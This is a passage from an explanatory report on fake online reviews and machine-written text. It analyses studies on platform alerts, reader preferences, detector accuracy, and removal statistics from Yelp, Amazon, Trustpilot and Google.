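The alerts benefited the platform. People who saw one rated the platform's integrity more highly, while the businesses named in alerts were harmed. Both on Yelp and in the laboratory, reviewers who had written about such a business later wrote better reviews of other businesses. Watson and colleagues conclude that more platforms should publish the fakes they catch rather than silently deleting them as Amazon does.

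Their evidence on the platform's image is more convincing than their evidence that customers punish the businesses. Ratings of those businesses fell as soon as the alert went up, but an owner whom Yelp has just exposed may stop buying five-star reviews, which would lower the average of new reviews even if no customer read the alert. The businesses were also unusual. Car dealers and movers were among the most common types, and their ratings were almost four times as likely as others to be one star. The researchers allowed for these lasting differences by comparing each business with itself over time, but that does not separate the customers' reaction from the owner's.

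Penn State's *Buyer beware fake reviews and what you can do* describes another study, which found that exposing firms that post or pay for fake reviews strongly increases consumer trust, but that only about a quarter of the review platforms observed did so. A general assurance may not be enough, since the notice in the British government's experiment made no measurable difference. A platform loses a business's goodwill when it names that business in an alert, so readers have more reason to believe the alert.

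Yi Cao, an accounting professor at George Mason University, calculated how much it hurts a business to get caught manipulating its reputation on a platform such as Yelp, and found that the damage is considerable, as George Mason University (2026) announced in August. This work is separate from the research on alerts by Watson and colleagues. In October, Scripps News' *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026) reported on a George Mason study suggesting that businesses that use fake praise can damage their reputation and lose consumers' trust. Such damage would give sellers a further reason to avoid fakes, but only where the platform exposes them, since a seller whose fake is quietly deleted by Amazon loses only the review.

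None of this research measures whether alerts raise a platform's revenue. People may think better of Yelp's integrity without relying more on its ratings. On Amazon, alerts would raise revenue only if the gain in trust outweighed the commission lost on products with fakes. Yelp has no such commission to lose, though it may have to put an alert on the page of a business that advertises with it. Publicizing fakes therefore costs Yelp less than it would cost Amazon, which may help explain why the two chose different policies.

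## 2022 to 2026: whether readers prefer machine-written text

Quietly removing fake reviews costs Amazon money because the reviews persuade people to buy. A platform could also lose money by filtering out synthetic content that deceives nobody, if its users like that content. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone has been able to produce fluent reviews, posts and stories for almost nothing. Readers in 2017 had already rated a neural network's restaurant reviews almost as useful as real ones. Results from later studies differ on how much readers like machine-written text, partly because readers in some of them knew or suspected that a machine had written it.

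### Votes on Yelp and Amazon

Knight, Bart and Yang (2025), in *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, collected 79,233 Yelp reviews of San Francisco restaurants from January 2022 to August 2023, and 124,513 Amazon reviews of cameras and related goods, mostly from 2018 to 2023. They ran the reviews through ZeroGPT, a commercial detector of AI-generated text, and compared the votes that flagged and unflagged reviews received.

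After ChatGPT's release, flagged Yelp reviews had about 0.9 fewer "useful" votes (16.6% of a standard deviation), and flagged Amazon reviews had about 4.6 fewer "helpful" votes (14.2% of a standard deviation). These gaps are large, since the average review had only 1.3 votes on Yelp and 6.5 on Amazon. They look small as fractions of a standard deviation because a few reviews collect huge numbers of votes, which makes the standard deviations large.

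Part of each gap is probably unrelated to AI, because reviews take time to collect votes and the flagged reviews came from the last months of the data, while the unflagged reviews were of every age. Knight and colleagues also followed the same reviewers from before ChatGPT's release to after it, adjusting for any general change between the two periods. Among nearly 5,000 Yelp reviewers, an increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with a fall of 6.5% of a standard deviation in useful votes. They could follow fewer than 1,300 reviewers on Amazon, where the estimated fall of 3.3% was not statistically significant.

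On Yelp, the fall occurred only among reviewers without an "Elite" badge, which Yelp awards each year after vetting a reviewer's work. The badge may reassure readers that a real customer wrote the review, or Elite reviewers may use AI more carefully.

ZeroGPT's errors add to the doubt about these votes. It flagged about 1.5% of Yelp reviews before ChatGPT existed and 2.3% in July 2023. On Amazon, the share rose from about 3% to 6%. If its false positive rate stayed the same, people wrote about two-thirds of the flagged Yelp reviews and half of the flagged Amazon ones. The machine-written remainder dates from ChatGPT's first year, so the votes are weak evidence of how readers respond to reviews from 2026 models.

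### The label and the wording

It is impossible to tell from votes alone whether readers dislike machine-written text itself or dislike text they think a machine wrote. Knight and colleagues tested these two effects separately in an experiment with 292 people. They had ChatGPT rewrite 25 real Yelp reviews. Each participant rated two reviews on a seven-point scale after the researchers told them, truthfully or not, that the customer or ChatGPT had written the text. The table compares the ratings with those for a real review attributed to the customer.

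| Text | Stated author | Usefulness | Authenticity |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Customer's own words | Customer | 0 | 0 |
| ChatGPT's version | Customer | +0.14 | −0.13 |
| ChatGPT's version | ChatGPT | −0.64 | −1.77 |
| Customer's own words | ChatGPT | −1.54 | −2.53 |

When readers believed that a customer had written the review, ChatGPT's wording made no statistically significant difference. The label penalty, the fall in perceived quality or engagement when content is said to be AI-made, was large for both real reviews and ChatGPT's text. It was larger for real reviews, perhaps because a first-person account of dinner seems dishonest coming from a chatbot.

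ChatGPT's versions kept the substance of a real customer's visit, so the experiment tested only the wording and not reviews of invented meals.

A second experiment, with 587 people, examined why the label lowers a review's ratings. All the reviews were real, but the researchers attributed them to the customer, to ChatGPT, or to the customer with ChatGPT as editor. They told half of the participants that the review was based on a "verified in-person experience". Without that assurance, usefulness ratings fell by 0.76 points when ChatGPT was named as the author and by 0.62 when it was named as the editor. With it, both kinds of review scored within about 0.15 points of an ordinary customer review. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the suspicion that nobody visited the restaurant.

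These results leave out people who read a "verified" review and still doubted that the visit had happened. The researchers planned this exclusion in advance, but it means the experiment measures the effect of verification only on people who believed it. Even among these people, a verified review attributed to ChatGPT scored 0.46 points lower on authenticity than a verified one attributed to the customer.

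### How machine text can win blind and lose on a real site

Most reviews on Yelp and Amazon carry no label, so readers have to guess whether AI wrote them. In their third experiment, Knight and colleagues showed 286 people a selection of 50 Yelp reviews without naming any author. ZeroGPT had flagged half of the reviews as AI-written. Participants rated each review and then estimated how much of it AI had written.

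Flagged reviews scored 0.15 points lower on usefulness than unflagged reviews. The gap was 0.31 points when the reader thought that AI had written at least half of the review, and a statistically insignificant 0.07 when the reader did not. These averages imply that readers suspected only about a third of the flagged reviews. The machine text that scores well is therefore mostly text that readers do not recognise as machine-written.

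Suppose that readers who take a machine-written review for a customer's rate it *b* points higher than a real one, that recognising it lowers their rating by *k* points, and that a share *s* of readers recognise it. Its average advantage is

*b* − *sk*.

The usefulness scores in the table give *b* = 0.14 and *k* = 0.78, so the machine's version would score higher if fewer than about 18% of readers recognised it. The estimate of *b* is too uncertain to make the 18% reliable, but the formula shows how the same text can win a blind comparison and lose on a site where readers are suspicious. Suspicion also hurts real reviews, which lose 1.54 points in the table when readers attribute them to ChatGPT, about twice as much as machine-written ones do.

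Some participants may have blamed AI for reviews they already disliked, since they rated the reviews before guessing whether AI wrote them. Book buyers seem to do this too. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that 4.4% complained of AI authorship. Some reviewers had concrete evidence, such as an author who did not exist, but others used "AI-generated" as shorthand for shallow or formulaic writing. Half of the critical reviews of the most suspected book mentioned AI, but the book still had a rating of 4.1 stars.

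Readers can recognize machine-written text and still sometimes prefer it. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, asked 100 people to compare answers from the question sites Zhihu, Quora and Reddit with answers from language models. Participants judged the model's answer less human-like in 93.3% of the pairs, but in 60.4% they would rather like or endorse it than the other answer. Many questions on these sites call for an explanation, which a reader can use without caring who wrote it. Participants made both judgments on the same screen, though, so one may have influenced the other.

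Zhang and colleagues also analysed 1.17 million real answers from these sites and found that the ones with the most votes tended to be emotional or memorable. When they asked models to write for higher engagement, the models mainly added evidence and step-by-step reasoning, but real answers with more of these features tended to get slightly fewer votes.

### Trained readers and general readers

Fiction, unlike a restaurant review, doesn't report a real experience, so readers can judge the writing alone. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. Three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions, with 20 sample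 passages from each author. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and machine passages in pairs without knowing which was which. The writers did not judge their own work.

The researchers also fine-tuned 30 versions of GPT-4o, training each one further on the complete works of one living author.

| Share of choices that favoured the machine | Trained readers | General readers |
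|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary prompting: closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Ordinary prompting: better written | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned: closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned: better written | 58% | 70% |

The published odds ratios look more dramatic than these shares. Each one divides the odds that a reader chooses the machine's passage by the odds that the reader chooses the human's. If *p* is the share of choices that go to the machine, the ratio is

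[*p* / (1 − *p*)]².

The ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, so anyone who reads it as ordinary odds will overestimate the preference. For trained readers' judgements of style after fine-tuning, the ratio of 8.16 corresponds to a 74% preference, whereas ordinary odds of 8.16 to 1 would mean 89%.

Fine-tuning also made the text harder to detect. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 97% of the passages from ordinary prompting but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones. Neither detector flagged any human passage. Under ordinary prompting, trained readers liked a passage less the more machine-like Pangram rated it, and clichés accounted for about 16% of this relationship. General readers did not show this pattern. Trained readers seem to notice some of the same habits that detectors pick up, and fine-tuning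 removes them.

The evidence for fine-tuning comes from only 30 machine-written passages, one per author. The task also favored the model, because fine-tuning trains it to imitate a particular writer, while the human writers had to put aside their own voices. The general readers agreed with each other little more than they would have by chance, so the 70% reflects a modest overall preference among people with very different tastes.

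The result was closer in a larger test, a blind quiz in The New York Times. Of the more than 86,000 people who took it, 54% preferred the AI-generated text, Chakrabarty and colleagues reported in a later revision of their paper. FlowingData (2026) pointed out that the quiz used short, isolated passages, which do not have to stay coherent for long, and expected human writers to do better in longer pieces.

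Earlier studies had disagreed much more. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) reanalysed five sets of blind ratings covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. Business students preferred a small model's film synopses to those of average writers 57.6% of the time. In another set, literature students preferred the machine-written text 23% of the time. Critics preferred GPT-4 to the novelist Patricio Pron 13% of the time, and experts preferred older models' stories to those from *The New Yorker* 2% of the time.

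To explain the differences, Marco and colleagues measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes of emotion, and trained a separate program to predict each reader's choices from them. The readers fell into two groups. The first, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability, sentence structure and rich vocabulary. The second, mostly experts, cared more about themes, rhythm and changes of emotion. Machine-written stories with clear, polished sentences can therefore please the first group but bore the second.

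Taste cannot fully explain the difference, because the experts also compared the machine text with better human writing. The imitation experiment avoids this problem because trained and general readers judged the same passages. Their views on quality still differed by about 30 percentage points under ordinary prompting and by 12 after fine-tuning.

Readers' preferences also depend on the kind of writing. Marco and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Porter and Machery in which ordinary readers preferred AI-generated poems to poems by canonical poets such as Shakespeare. But *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) reports that readers of literary translations more often preferred the human version for its dialogue and word choice.

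### When readers know and don't mind

Dibia cites 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. But the drop in trust varies widely, and some recent studies found none.

In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had 254 Americans read one of two very short stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Readers who were told a human wrote the story rated it 4.72 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.52 for those told Claude wrote it and 4.37 for those given no author. The differences were not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a modest penalty for the Claude label. It also excluded the 43 people who could not recall the stated author, so a label might have an even smaller effect on a real site, where people pay less attention.

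The label changed how much work readers imagined had gone into the story. They typically estimated that it took the human 148 minutes to write and Claude 6, and those who imagined more work tended to enjoy the story more. People who disliked AI were also less willing to recommend a story with Claude's name on it. How much a label hurts a platform could therefore vary widely with its audience.

Users of X rated openly labelled AI fact-checks as more helpful than human-written ones. X's Community Notes lets users attach short, sourced corrections to misleading posts and rate the helpfulness of other users' notes. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) used 108,169 ratings to compare 1,332 human notes with 1,614 labelled notes that the researchers' AI system posted between November 2025 and January 2026. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters near the political centre gave human notes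 about 0.79 and AI notes about 0.10 more. The advantage shrank towards both political extremes.

The AI notes usually appeared later than the human ones, so fewer people saw them and a smaller share qualified for public display on X. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes still scored slightly higher. Their system had an advantage because it posted only when it found enough evidence and its draft passed quality checks. Even so, the result fits the experiments on reviews. Raters credited the AI notes with better sources and more neutral language, and a note can be useful without its writer having first-hand experience.

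AI help appears to have small effects in professional writing. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found no general penalty for AI-altered posts when readers were not told about the AI. More detailed prompts made the posts seem more trustworthy and transparent, but also easier to recognise as AI-made.

The machine-learning conference ICML randomly assigned its 2026 peer reviewers to a stricter or looser policy on AI use. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that the looser policy raised the perceived quality of reviews by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, partly by making them longer. The effect of AI on an individual review may be larger, because the policy changed only some reviewers' behavior. Pangram estimated that people wrote 52% of the reviews without AI under the stricter policy and 37% under the looser one.

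### What people buy when nobody tells them

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels on Amazon through an AI detector and matched the novels to sales records. None of the books disclosed whether AI had helped to write them. Those in which the detector attributed more than a quarter of the text to AI made up 20% of titles but 12.1% of copies sold up to 90 days after release. Per title, they sold about half as many copies as books with no detected AI text.

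The books carried no label, so a label penalty cannot explain the gap, though readers may have recognised some of the writing as machine-written. The gap may also reflect differences between authors who used AI and those who didn't. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, likewise found that readers use AI-containing books less, but attributed most of the difference to which authors adopt AI. Authors whose books sold poorly before ChatGPT may have continued to sell poorly after adopting AI.

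These novels had low average sales, but by the second quarter of 2026, books with substantial AI text made up about 20% of the sales that Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues observed. Their growing share is weak evidence that readers were coming to like them more, because the number of such books was also rising.

### What a filter gives up

When a platform removes a popular item, it loses only the engagement that doesn't move to other items. Novels with substantial AI text earned 11.3% of early revenue in the Amazon sample. If Amazon removed them all and readers spent three-quarters of that money on other books, that revenue would fall by about 2.8%. On a review site, the loss could be close to zero for a restaurant with hundreds of reviews, since people found customers' own words about as useful as ChatGPT's. The loss would be greater for a new restaurant with three reviews, because there would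 be no replacement for a deleted review.

A label hurts the platform only if readers notice it and care. In the studies of short fiction and fact-checking notes, labels had little or no such effect, but readers penalised labelled restaurant reviews heavily unless they believed that the reviewer had visited. This is reasonable, because readers want to know what happened to a customer, and in a blind comparison they are likely to assume that there was one. If a label makes people ignore a fake review, the platform loses engagement that rested on a false belief. The same label also drives readers away from an honest diner's review if she only used ChatGPT to tidy her sentences.

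How much engagement a platform would lose by filtering also depends on which machine text the filter can detect. In the imitation experiment, Pangram caught nearly all the prompted passages, which trained readers disliked and general readers slightly preferred. It missed nearly all the fine-tuned passages, which both groups preferred. A platform for serious readers could therefore use such a filter and lose little that its users value, but the most appealing machine-written text would remain on the platform.

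## 2023 to 2026: detection and adaptation once language models write the reviews

A platform has to recognise machine-written reviews before it can remove or label them. Commercial detectors caught nearly every passage of fiction that language models wrote from ordinary prompts, but those passages were up to 450 words long, while the average Trustpilot review has 33. Since 2023, people faking reviews have also been able to use language models far better than the programs that already fooled readers in 2017 and 2019.

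### Readers do little better than guessing

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), Meng, Harvey and colleagues showed 288 British adults 50 reviews of home and kitchen products. Half came from Amazon, and OpenAI's o1 wrote the other half from the products' details, with instructions to imitate Amazon customers. Participants imagined they worked in Amazon's quality assurance department and marked each review as human-written or AI-generated. They were right 50.8% of the time.

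Participants marked 35.8% of the machine-written reviews as fake, but also 34.2% of the real ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. Their confidence ratings averaged 67, but confident participants were no more accurate than hesitant ones. Familiarity with language models didn't help either. Accuracy rose slightly as participants worked through the reviews, then levelled off at around 51.5%.

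People were more suspicious of reviews with high ratings, so they caught more of the machine-written ones but also rejected more of the real ones. *Genuine or Fake?* (Fröhnel, Santelmann and Zarnekow, 2025) found a similar weakness. The 151 consumers in the study classified 906 reviews with 53.2% accuracy, about three percentage points better than guessing, and did worse on negative machine-written fakes. Fake reviews that attack a competitor therefore arouse less suspicion than those that praise the seller's own product.

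People also struggle to recognize AI-generated content other than reviews. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) examined 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. Seventeen of the studies found no clear evidence that people could beat chance. Of 24 accuracy estimates for text, only two were clearly above 50%. The studies differed too much to average them all, but in those on application statements and academic writing, people were right 58% of the time on average.

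This count may understate what some readers can do. Ramos calculated each margin of error from the number of readers, so the result of a study with two readers could not be clearly above chance, however accurate they were. In one such study, two people who rated applications to a physical therapy programme identified AI-generated statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Moderators who read suspicious reviews every day might develop a similar skill. In another small study, people who knew they might be talking to a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who weren't warned.

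### Short reviews give detectors little to work with

Meng and colleagues also had seven leading chat models classify their 50 reviews, three times each. None exceeded about 50% accuracy, and on average they detected only 9% of the machine-written reviews. Grok-3 classified every review as real, and o1 detected its own writing once in 75 attempts. The models tended to classify long reviews as real, which raised their accuracy on the genuine reviews and lowered it on the fakes.

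These models date from early 2025 and were general chatbots without special training for the task. Results for purpose-built detectors vary widely. A classifier trained on GPT-2's reviews recognised them with about 97% accuracy, but in a 2025 study that Ramos includes, Fiedler and Döpke found that AI detectors did only slightly better than chance on excerpts resembling German theses.

Length can make a large difference. Suppose that a detector gives each word a score for how typical it is of a machine, and adds the scores up. If the scores are independent, the gap between the average totals for human and machine text, in standard deviations, is

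*d*√*n*,

where *n* is the number of words and *d* is the gap for a single word. If the gap is 4 standard deviations at 450 words, it is only about 1.1 at 33 words. With a false positive rate of 2%, this detector would catch 97% of the long machine-written passages but 17% of the short reviews.

Real detectors score words in context, so these numbers are only an illustration. They suggest that judging all of an account's reviews together would help. Ten 33-word reviews would raise the detector's recall to about 91%. This doesn't work for an account that posts only once.

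Detectors also have to keep up with new models. Meng and colleagues cite work by Kovács (2024) and by Wu and colleagues (2025) suggesting that detectors may fail when nobody knows which model wrote the text. In the fiction experiment, fine-tuning the model hid nearly all of its passages from Pangram. A platform can retrain its detector on text from each newly released model, but it may never get sample text from a privately adapted one.

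Light editing blurs the line between human-written and generated reviews. A customer who asks a chatbot to correct her spelling produces mixed text, and so does a seller who rewrites part of a generated review. A detector strict enough to catch the seller is likely to flag the customer too. Detectors can also flag people who wrote without a chatbot. ZeroGPT flagged about 1.5% of Yelp reviews from before ChatGPT existed.

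### A perfect detector would still flag honest customers

Suppose a detector recognises machine writing without error, and 500 of 10,000 reviews are fake. The table shows the results when AI use is still uncommon among honest customers, and after it has spread among both honest customers and fakers.

| | AI use uncommon | AI use widespread |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fake reviews written with AI | 250 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
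| Honest reviews written with AI | 950 of 9,500 | 2,850 of 9,500 |
| Reviews flagged | 1,200 | 3,300 |
| Share of flagged reviews that are fake | 21% | 14% |
| Share of fakes caught | 50% | 90% |

As AI use spreads, the detector catches more of the fakes, but honest reviews make up an even larger share of what it flags. A platform that deleted every flagged review in the second case would lose 30% of its honest reviews and still miss the fakes that people wrote.

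The experiments with readers have the same limitation. The 25 Amazon reviews that Meng and colleagues counted as real were a random sample, so a few may have been paid for. If so, participants who mistook one of those for machine-written were still right to suspect deception.

Signs of machine writing are more useful when combined with other clues, such as account history and timing. Forty polished reviews from new accounts in a single week are more suspicious than one polished review from a customer with a ten-year history.

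### Trustpilot ratings after new OpenAI models

In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) examined whether reviews as a whole changed when language models became cheaper or better, without trying to identify individual machine-written reviews. Using 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024, they compared the week before with the week after each of ten dates on which OpenAI cut prices, released new models or did both. These two-week windows contained 2.8 million reviews of about 72,000 companies.

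Dover had helped to compare hotel reviews on TripAdvisor and Expedia, and the new study uses the same idea within one site. Verified reviews should be harder to fake in bulk than unverified ones. If *U* is the average rating of unverified reviews and *V* that of verified reviews, the estimated effect is

(*U*(after) − *U*(before)) − (*V*(after) − *V*(before)).

Subtracting the change in verified reviews from the change in unverified ones removes the effect of anything that influences both equally, such as a postal strike. Unverified ratings were already about one star lower on average, perhaps because companies invite satisfied customers to leave verified reviews. The method works despite this gap, provided the gap would have stayed the same without OpenAI's announcements. The gap showed no significant trend in the week before them.

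| Type of event | Dates | Average rating | One-star share | Five-star share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All events | 10 | −0.017 stars | +0.34 points | −0.46 points |
| New models only | 4 | −0.032 stars | +0.70 points | −0.86 points |
| Price cuts only | 4 | −0.005 stars | −0.02 points | −0.16 points |
| Both on the same day | 2 | −0.011 stars | +0.20 points | −0.34 points |

Only the changes in the first two rows are statistically significant. After a new model came out, unverified reviews became slightly more negative relative to verified ones. Across all ten dates, this shift was largest three to five days after the announcement and then faded.

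The lack of response to price cuts is not surprising. In March 2023, OpenAI charged $0.002 per 1,000 tokens (fragments of words) for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A short review and its instructions might take 300 tokens, so 1,000 reviews would have cost about 60 cents, while agents on Facebook earned $4 or $5 per review. The text was already almost free, and cheaper tokens don't help with the faker's remaining problems, which are getting accounts that look real and avoiding discovery.

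Lerman and colleagues also found that after new releases, companies were more likely to get bursts of 20 to 99 unverified reviews in one day, relative to verified ones. The increase was about 0.01 percentage points, or roughly a tenth of the usual frequency of these rare bursts. The evidence is weaker for individual release dates, because the numbers of verified and unverified reviews were already diverging before most of them.

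### Attacks on rivals, or a filter that catches praise

Lerman and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that companies use new models to write fake negative reviews of their competitors. If Trustpilot discovers fake praise, the company being praised is the obvious suspect, but a fake complaint could come from any rival. A convincing complaint also needs more detail than a line of praise, so a better model may help more with complaints.

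Average ratings fell most among companies with 50 to 80 reviews and those with more than 431. A few bad reviews can seriously hurt a company that has few reviews, and a large company has many customers for competitors to take. However, the estimate for the smaller companies was only marginally significant, and the one-star share did not increase significantly in either group.

Fake negative reviews of rivals are plausible on Trustpilot because an unverified review there requires no purchase. On Amazon, an attacker who wants a verified review has to buy the rival's product at full price. TripAdvisor also let people post reviews without a booking, and the evidence that hotels posted fake negative reviews of their neighbours was stronger than the evidence that they posted fake positive reviews of themselves.

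However, a change in Trustpilot's filter could produce the same pattern. The data contain only reviews that survived moderation, so the share of one-star reviews would rise if the filter removed more five-star ones.

| | One-star share | Five-star share | Average rating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Measured after new models | +0.70 points | −0.86 points | −0.032 stars |
| Rivals add 12 one-star reviews | +0.71 points | −0.59 points | −0.026 stars |
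| The filter removes 17 more five-star reviews | +0.69 points | −0.86 points | −0.031 stars |

In this example, stricter filtering of praise matches the measurements more closely, but both explanations fit because the true fall in the five-star share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.3 points. The number of reviews should distinguish the two explanations, because attacks add reviews and filtering removes them. Lerman and colleagues found no reliable increase in the number of one-star reviews, but those counts had been drifting before the announcements, so they don't show which one is right.

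Even an unchanged filter could also catch fake praise better than fake attacks. If sellers used each new model to write both, and Trustpilot removed most of the praise, the surviving fakes would look like a wave of attacks. Lerman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out an effect of filtering. They consider a general change in the filter less likely, because it would not obviously affect the smallest and largest companies most or produce short bursts at particular companies. They also expect platforms to respond to a new model more slowly than the people who write fakes do.

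Honest customers are another possible source of the change. Angry ones may use a new model to write complaints, which would give Trustpilot more machine-written one-star reviews without any increase in fraud.

The timing of the effect is another reason to doubt that language models caused it. GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, was the cheapest text generator among the new models and so the obvious choice for mass-producing reviews, but the average rating fell by only 0.012 stars after its release. It fell by 0.036 stars after OpenAI released a model for live conversation on 18 December, though that estimate is not statistically significant. The following week was the one before Christmas, when late deliveries may have led to more complaints in unverified reviews than in verified ones. With only four release dates, one or two unusual weeks could account for much of the result. The study's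 margins of error allow for differences between companies but not for unusual weeks.

Unverified reviews did not become more alike after the announcements, although the researchers expected machine-written reviews to resemble each other more than human ones do. Nor did their length change reliably. The study is therefore moderately good evidence that unverified ratings fell around some releases, but weak evidence that rivals were responsible. It cannot show how common machine-written fakes are, since it measures only short-term changes.

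### Machine-written reviews with a purchase badge

On Amazon, machine-written reviews are more often favourable than other reviews. Spero (2025), in *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, reports that Pangram ran its detector on 30,000 reviews of 500 best-selling products and flagged 909 reviews as AI-generated. Five-star ratings made up 74% of the flagged reviews and 59% of the others, while one-star ratings made up 10% of the flagged reviews and 22% of the others.

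Pangram sells the detector, so it benefits from alarm about machine-written reviews. The 3% is also sensitive to error, because each additional percentage point in the false positive rate would wrongly flag almost 300 more reviews. The sample covers only reviews on the front pages of popular products, so it does not give a rate for the whole site.

The extra five-star reviews could come from paid fakes. If honest customers who used AI gave five stars 59% of the time, and every fake gave five stars, about 37% of the flagged reviews would have to be fake to bring the five-star share to 74%. That mixture would leave about 14% of the flagged reviews with one star, somewhat more than the 10% Pangram found. Alternatively, satisfied customers may be more willing than dissatisfied ones to let a chatbot write for them, which would mean fewer fakes. Spero accepts that some of the flagged reviews probably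 came from well-meaning customers.

These results are compatible with those from Trustpilot. Pangram counted every machine-written review it found, whoever posted it, while Lerman and colleagues measured changes in the weeks around new releases. Sellers' incentives also differ between the two sites, because refund deals make verified praise on Amazon much cheaper than a verified attack on a competitor.

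Pangram found that 93% of the flagged reviews had Amazon's "Verified Purchase" badge, and Spero concludes that the badge is no longer a reliable sign of trust. But Spero doesn't give the share of human-written reviews that had it. If that share was also 93%, the badge wouldn't help identify AI-written reviews. The badge is only meant to confirm a purchase, which an honest customer who used ChatGPT would also have made.

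The verified-purchase badge was already weak evidence of honesty before ChatGPT, because sellers could refund the buyer. But verification still makes fakes expensive, which matters more now that a language model can write a review for a fraction of a cent. A verified fake for a $30 product that costs $10 to make still costs the seller about $17.50, almost none of which pays for the writing.

Meng and colleagues argue that review systems are vulnerable to automated fraud unless they rely on trustworthy proof of purchase. This is compatible with Pangram's finding if a proof-of-purchase badge limits how many fake reviews a seller can afford but doesn't prove that any single review is independent. A platform still needs other evidence, such as groups of products that share reviewers, to find sellers who are willing to pay for fakes.

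### What Trustpilot and Google removed

Platforms report removing far more reviews than they did a few years ago. Trustpilot removed 6.1% of the reviews it received in 2023, 7.4% in 2024 and 11% in 2025. Its removals rose 73% between 2024 and 2025, from 4.5 million to 7.8 million, while submissions grew only about 15%, to 70 million.

Trustpilot has presented such increases as a success. Its announcement, in SalesTechStar's *Trustpilot Trust Report*, describes the rise from 6.1% to 7.4% as evidence that its technology was "scaling and improving". TechInformed's *Trustpilot tackles review bombing with AI* attributes the rise partly to a growing volume of content, though more content doesn't by itself raise the share that a filter removes.

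Trustpilot also puts warnings on the pages of companies that persistently break its rules. It had 10,338 active warnings in 2025, 20% more than the year before, according to Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026). Removals of fake reviews grew much faster, possibly because Trustpilot caught more from companies it had already warned, or from companies that had not broken the rules often enough to be warned.

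Google blocked or removed 292 million reviews in 2025. According to RepuGen, which studies reviews of healthcare providers and cites Google's transparency report, 221 million of these had already appeared on live profiles, so Google stopped only about a quarter before anyone could read them. The total does not show how long the rest stayed up, which matters a great deal to the seller's profit.

*Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days* (Rijo, October 2026) describes an outside study that gives some information on when reviews are deleted. Reviewflowz, a company that sells review-management software, picked 9,048 business profiles at random from the United States and 40 European countries, excluding Britain, and downloaded every review each morning from 11 to 24 August. It counted a review as deleted if the review was on one complete list and missing from the next.

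Of 25,895 new reviews, 1.95% disappeared within seven days. Older reviews disappeared much less often, and the whole panel of 4.88 million reviews lost only 4,590, or about 0.1%, in two weeks. Google therefore does much of its visible filtering soon after publication, whereas reviews that Amazon deleted in 2019 and 2020 had stayed up for a median of 53 days. But fakes that aren't caught in the first week may stay up for years, and the study can't show how many there are.

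The reviews most likely to disappear had one star, came from people posting for the first time or belonged to businesses with almost perfect ratings. A filter that caught malicious reviews and paid praise would produce this pattern. But business owners have a strong reason to report bad reviews and little reason to report good ones, so Google probably receives more complaints about honest one-star reviews than about fake five-star ones. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Deleting Local Reviews More Than Ever* (2025) relays a report that legal takedowns in Germany were removing negative reviews in large numbers. These takedowns count toward the platform's total removals whether or not the reviews were fake.

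Deletions are also very uneven across businesses. Four American pest-control chains and two Spanish gyms accounted for about a third of them (1,568 of 4,590), and Reviewflowz left these businesses out of most of its calculations. In April, Google had told businesses not to have staff ask customers to mention them by name in reviews. Yet reviews that named a person were about as likely to disappear as others at the same business (1.01 times as likely), though Reviewflowz could not see which of them staff had asked for.

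The outside count is hard to reconcile with Google's own. Google published more than a billion reviews in 2025, so 221 million deletions would equal at most about 22% of that year's reviews, though some of the deleted reviews were probably from earlier years. The panel left out large chains and most businesses with fewer than 100 reviews, where fakes may be more common. It covered only two weeks and did not include reviews that Google blocked before publication.

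### The same rise with fewer fakes or more

Trustpilot's removals rose from about 6% of submissions in 2023 to 11% in 2025. At least three quite different histories would produce those figures.

| | Fakes among submissions | Recall | Genuine reviews wrongly removed | Fakes among published reviews |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The filter improves | 12% → 12% | 50% → 92% | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 1.1% |
| Fraud grows | 7.5% → 13.75% | 80% → 80% | 0% → 0% | 1.6% → 3.1% |
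| The filter makes more mistakes | 7.5% → 7.5% | 80% → 80% | 0% → 5.4% | 1.6% → 1.7% |

The last column, the share of fakes a reader sees on the site, matters most to that reader. It falls by more than four-fifths in the first case and almost doubles in the second. In the third it hardly changes, but Trustpilot deletes about one in 19 honest reviews. What actually happened may combine all three cases, since Trustpilot introduced new detection models in 2025 and language models made fakes cheaper to write over the same period.

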